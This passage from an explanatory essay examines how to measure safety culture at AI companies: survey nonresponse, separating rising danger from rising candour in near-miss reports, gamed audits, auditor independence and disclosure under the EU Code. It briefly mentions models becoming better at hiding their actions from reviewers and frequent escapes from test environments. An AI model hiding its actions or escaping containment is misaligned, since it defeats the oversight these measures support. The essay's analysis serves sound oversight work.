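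If 40 of 100 staff do not answer a survey, they may just be busy. But people who are afraid to object may also doubt that the survey is anonymous, in which case those with the most to report are the least likely to answer. The IAEA warns that a response rate below 70 per cent can further weaken the results. The problem remains even at 70 per cent. If 63 of the 70 respondents gave the favourable answer, the true figure for all 100 staff could be anywhere from 63 to 93 per cent.

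An assessor can narrow the range by interviewing some of the people who did not reply. Suppose an independent interviewer speaks to 20 of the 40, chosen at random, and ten say they feel free to object. The best estimate for the team is then 74 per cent, give or take about six points. This assumes that people answer an interviewer as honestly as they would an anonymous form, which they may not.

It also matters who gave the unfavourable answers. If the six who did not feel free to object all worked in a ten-person team that tests models, at least 60 per cent of that team would be reluctant to speak, while the company-wide result would still be 90 per cent favourable. Results for each team would reveal this, but in a team of ten a manager might guess who had said what. An outside assessor could see the detailed results and give managers only the conclusion.

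### More danger or more candour

Suppose a company does 20,000 test runs every quarter, and its staff report 20 near misses in one quarter and 40 in the next. If there were 100 near misses in the first quarter, staff reported 20 per cent of them. The increase could mean that near misses doubled to 200 and staff still reported 20 per cent, or that near misses stayed at 100 and staff reported 40 per cent.

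To find out, the company needs a count of near misses that does not rely on staff reporting them. Suppose reviewers check a random half of the runs in each quarter, using software to pick out the transcripts worth reading. For each near miss they find, they note whether staff had already reported it. The table shows what they would find on average.

| Evidence | First quarter | Second quarter, if danger doubled | Second quarter, if candour doubled |
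|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses reported by staff | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Near misses found by reviewers in half of the runs | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of the reviewers' finds that staff had reported | 20% | 20% | 40% |

The truth could lie in between. If near misses rose to 150 and staff reported 27 per cent of them, there would again be about 40 reports, and the reviewers would find about 75 near misses. The comparison still works if the software overlooks the same share of near misses in both quarters, but it would fail if a new model had become better at hiding its actions. The number of runs also matters, because a company that doubled its testing would expect twice as many near misses at the same level of danger.

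The reports themselves are weaker evidence of whether staff have become more candid or the work more dangerous. Greater candour would probably bring more reports of minor events, more admissions of people's own mistakes, and reports from teams that had never sent any, while greater danger would be more likely to show up as more serious events. Managers who set a target for reducing near misses could easily get fewer reports instead, and would then know less about both candour and danger.

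### Gaming, independence and secrecy

These measures become less trustworthy once a company stands to gain from a good result. Managers can coach staff before interviews, schedule a survey just after bonuses, or invite an observer to an unusually frank meeting. Combining methods makes this harder, because someone would have to manipulate the survey, the minutes and the interviews consistently. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own criteria and prevent companies from gaming them.

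Audits may do little where people are not interested in safety. *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* points out that fraudulent companies pass audits and that carmakers have cheated on emissions tests. It adds that checklists, drills and other routines that sustain safety cultures elsewhere are harder to apply to AI risks that are rare, lie in the future or fall mostly on other people. The incidents of 2026 weaken this argument somewhat, because escapes from test environments are now frequent enough to practise for. Staff could rehearse stopping a test within 30 minutes of an alarm, as other workers rehearse fire evacuations.

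An auditor also has reason to be lenient if the company it audits pays its fee and can hire someone else next year. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work on standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable verdict, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They want a separate body to be able to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Limits on what outsiders can examine and publish, such as those OpenAI set after the Hugging Face attack, also threaten independence.

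Secrecy protects the people who talk to an assessor and the company's designs. It may also have helped INPO, because executives could admit faults without publicity. But customers and neighbours can't see private findings, so they have to trust that someone acted on them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary.

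The EU Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore survey its staff every year and never release the results. Without exposing anyone, it could publish details such as who carried out the assessment, how many people answered, how many serious weaknesses the assessors found and how many of those it had fixed a year later.
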